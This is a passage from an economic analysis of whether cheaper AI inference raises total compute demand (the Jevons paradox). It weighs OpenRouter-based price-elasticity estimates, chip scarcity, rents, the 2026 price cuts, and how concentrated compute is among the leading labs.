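Nobody has published an experiment of this kind, but three studies have estimated how use varies with price. All three use data from OpenRouter, so they can't confirm that the estimates hold in other markets.

The study by Demirer and colleagues has the best design. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and they charge different prices for it. The team collected the daily tokens for each provider's version of each model, 32,539 observations in all, and estimated how much lower use was when the price was 1% higher. The regressions also took account of speed, delay and the maximum length of the input:

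| What the regression holds constant | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Model on each date, and provider of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. The third, which the team prefers, compares providers of the same model on the same day and controls for lasting differences between them. It is slightly above one, but its standard error is 0.22 and its 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

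Demirer and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. If one company cuts its price for a DeepSeek model by 10% and takes 11% more tokens, all of them from another company, its own elasticity is about 1.1 and total use hasn't changed. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than the one for a single provider. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. (Two of the four economists work at Microsoft, whose chief executive did more than anyone to popularize the Jevons argument.)

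Lower prices could have a larger effect on demand over several years. A company that sees a lower price today may need a year to build a product around it, and a study of daily prices can't measure that delayed demand.

*State of AI* reports a much lower figure, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07, which means that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The study fits a line through one point per model, with no adjustment for quality. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B and had about 8,500 times the usage, but this doesn't mean that Qwen would gain customers by raising its price. Such pairs push the estimate toward zero. The study does not claim to establish causes, though it reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox in the heavy use of cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

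In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi estimated that the price elasticity of demand for tokens was almost exactly one. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume.

With the formula for total compute, *k*^(*e* − 1), these figures show how much efficiency alone could have done. The table assumes that providers pass on the whole saving:

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Total compute after a 3x efficiency gain | After a 9x gain |
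|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | *State of AI* | 0.36x | 0.13x |
| 0.68 | Demirer and colleagues, low end | 0.70x | 0.50x |
| 1.00 | whoisnnamdi | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues, preferred | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 1.54 | Demirer and colleagues, high end | 1.8x | 3.3x |

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At an elasticity of 1.11, a threefold efficiency gain would have increased total compute by only 13%, and a ninefold gain by 27%. Efficiency could explain the whole tripling only if the elasticity were near the top of the range, and it would have reduced total compute if the elasticity were near the bottom. The long-run elasticity may well be higher than any value in that range, but nobody has measured it.

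A single figure for the whole market also does not show the large differences between uses. In late 2025 OpenRouter's customers chose much stronger models for programming than for translation, and paid about 17 cents per million input tokens for translation. Even cheaper translation would probably not give people many more documents to translate. Demand for programming has more room to grow, because a company can always ask for more software, more tests or a second attempt.

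### Scarce chips

The Jevons formula assumes that companies can buy as many chips as they want, but in 2026 they couldn't. Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers of data-center capacity delivered late, and Axios reported that even record spending was not enough to meet demand. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) suggested that a shortage of compute was behind Anthropic's reported agreement to pay Google $200 billion over five years. When chips are this scarce, their number mostly depends on how fast factories and data centers can expand, and an efficiency gain changes how much each chip earns.

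Rents are therefore another check on the argument. Let *S* be the factor by which the supply of compute grows, *k* the efficiency gain, *e* the elasticity, and *A* the growth in demand from everything except price.

1. The chips can now perform *k* × *S* times as many tasks.
2. To sell them all, providers have to change the price per task by a factor of (*A* ÷ (*k* × *S*))^(1/*e*).
3. Each unit of compute performs *k* times as many tasks, so its earnings change by *k* × (*A* ÷ (*k* × *S*))^(1/*e*).

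If supply and efficiency both tripled in a year and nothing else changed, an elasticity of 1.11 would mean that earnings per unit of compute fell by 59%. Rents actually rose by about 30%. For the formula to produce that rise, demand from other sources must have grown about 3.6-fold. The calculation is rough, because the rent figure covers only part of 2026 and rents don't follow earnings exactly. But unless the elasticity is far above the estimates, better models, agents or other new sources must have added a great deal of demand.

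Memory accounts for a growing share of AI chip costs, even though labs in both countries have been shrinking their caches. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Either demand for memory grew faster than smaller caches could reduce it, or limited production pushed up the price. Probably both happened, since longer contexts and agents need much more cache.

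Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once running frontier models, or billions running efficient open ones. Customers would need work for more than ten times as many agents to fill the same memory with the efficient models.

### After the price cuts of 2026

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% without changing the model, which makes the cut close to a natural experiment. Customers would use six times as many tokens if the price elasticity of demand were 1.11, and still 2.4 times as many if it were 0.55.

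That doesn't make it a good test of the Jevons argument. The serving improvements that OpenAI quantified reduced compute per token by a factor of only about 1.4, far less than the price fell. If these were the only improvements, Luna's total compute use would rise once its token use grew by more than about 40%, which requires a price elasticity of demand of just 0.21. Most of that growth would come from OpenAI accepting less money per token. A price war can therefore raise total compute use even when demand is inelastic, and the resulting data look much like a Jevons paradox. Some of the additional tokens would also come from customers switching from other companies' models.

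Woolf reports figures for a wider group of customers from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to AI models. By October, the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level while total spending had risen, so customers must have used at least 2.3 times as many tokens. This suggests an elasticity above one only if the increase was a response to lower prices. If token use was already growing tenfold a year, it would have multiplied by 2.6 in five months or 3.2 in six without any response to the cuts. The average cost can also fall without any provider changing its prices, if customers reuse more cached text or switch to smaller models. Woolf attributes the higher spending to models improving faster than they became cheaper.

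The cloud companies hardly changed their spending plans. Their combined forecast for 2026 was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, after most of the price cuts. Ordering and installing chips takes longer than a few months, so a response could appear only later. All the signs are that the companies will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. But they had been raising their forecasts since January, so a further rise wouldn't show that the price cuts had caused it.

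### Companies that try to use less

Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies that responded to rising AI bills by limiting their use or looking for cheaper models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is evidence that demand for AI is limited at current prices. It is weaker evidence against the Jevons paradox, since customers who cut back when AI is expensive may use much more when it becomes cheap.

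A firm that gives its programmers a fixed AI budget has a price elasticity of demand of exactly one, so if providers pass on an efficiency gain fully through lower prices, the firm's total compute use doesn't change. Only firms that raise their budgets because AI has become better value can produce a Jevons paradox.

Switching to a cheaper model usually reduces compute per task, though a lower price can also reflect a lower margin. Until 2026, low prices alone had limited appeal. Demirer and colleagues calculate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured quality, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. The price war suggests that open-weight models have since put more competitive pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

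### How much of the growth belongs to compute-rich firms?

Almost all the spending in the first table comes from firms that develop leading models or rent chips to those that do. But much of the compute they own goes to other uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI added the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s that year, roughly a tenth of the growth in the world's stock. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but Google rents many of its chips to customers, and outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts DeepMind's compute between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so it is uncertain how the leading labs rank by compute.

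OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, are taking a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. Labs restricted by export controls also have much less money to expand. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

We would expect this concentration among richer companies with better access to chips, even if DeepSeek had never published a paper. These companies can also meet most of any extra demand that efficiency creates. But if a threefold efficiency gain adds only 13% to total demand, that increase is small compared with the growth they achieved by raising money and selling better models.

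Meta, a compute-rich lab, is treating efficiency and expansion as compatible in its plans for its Muse models. It told investors in October 2026 that Muse was very expensive to run, and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it hoped would make Muse profitable. In the same quarter, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.
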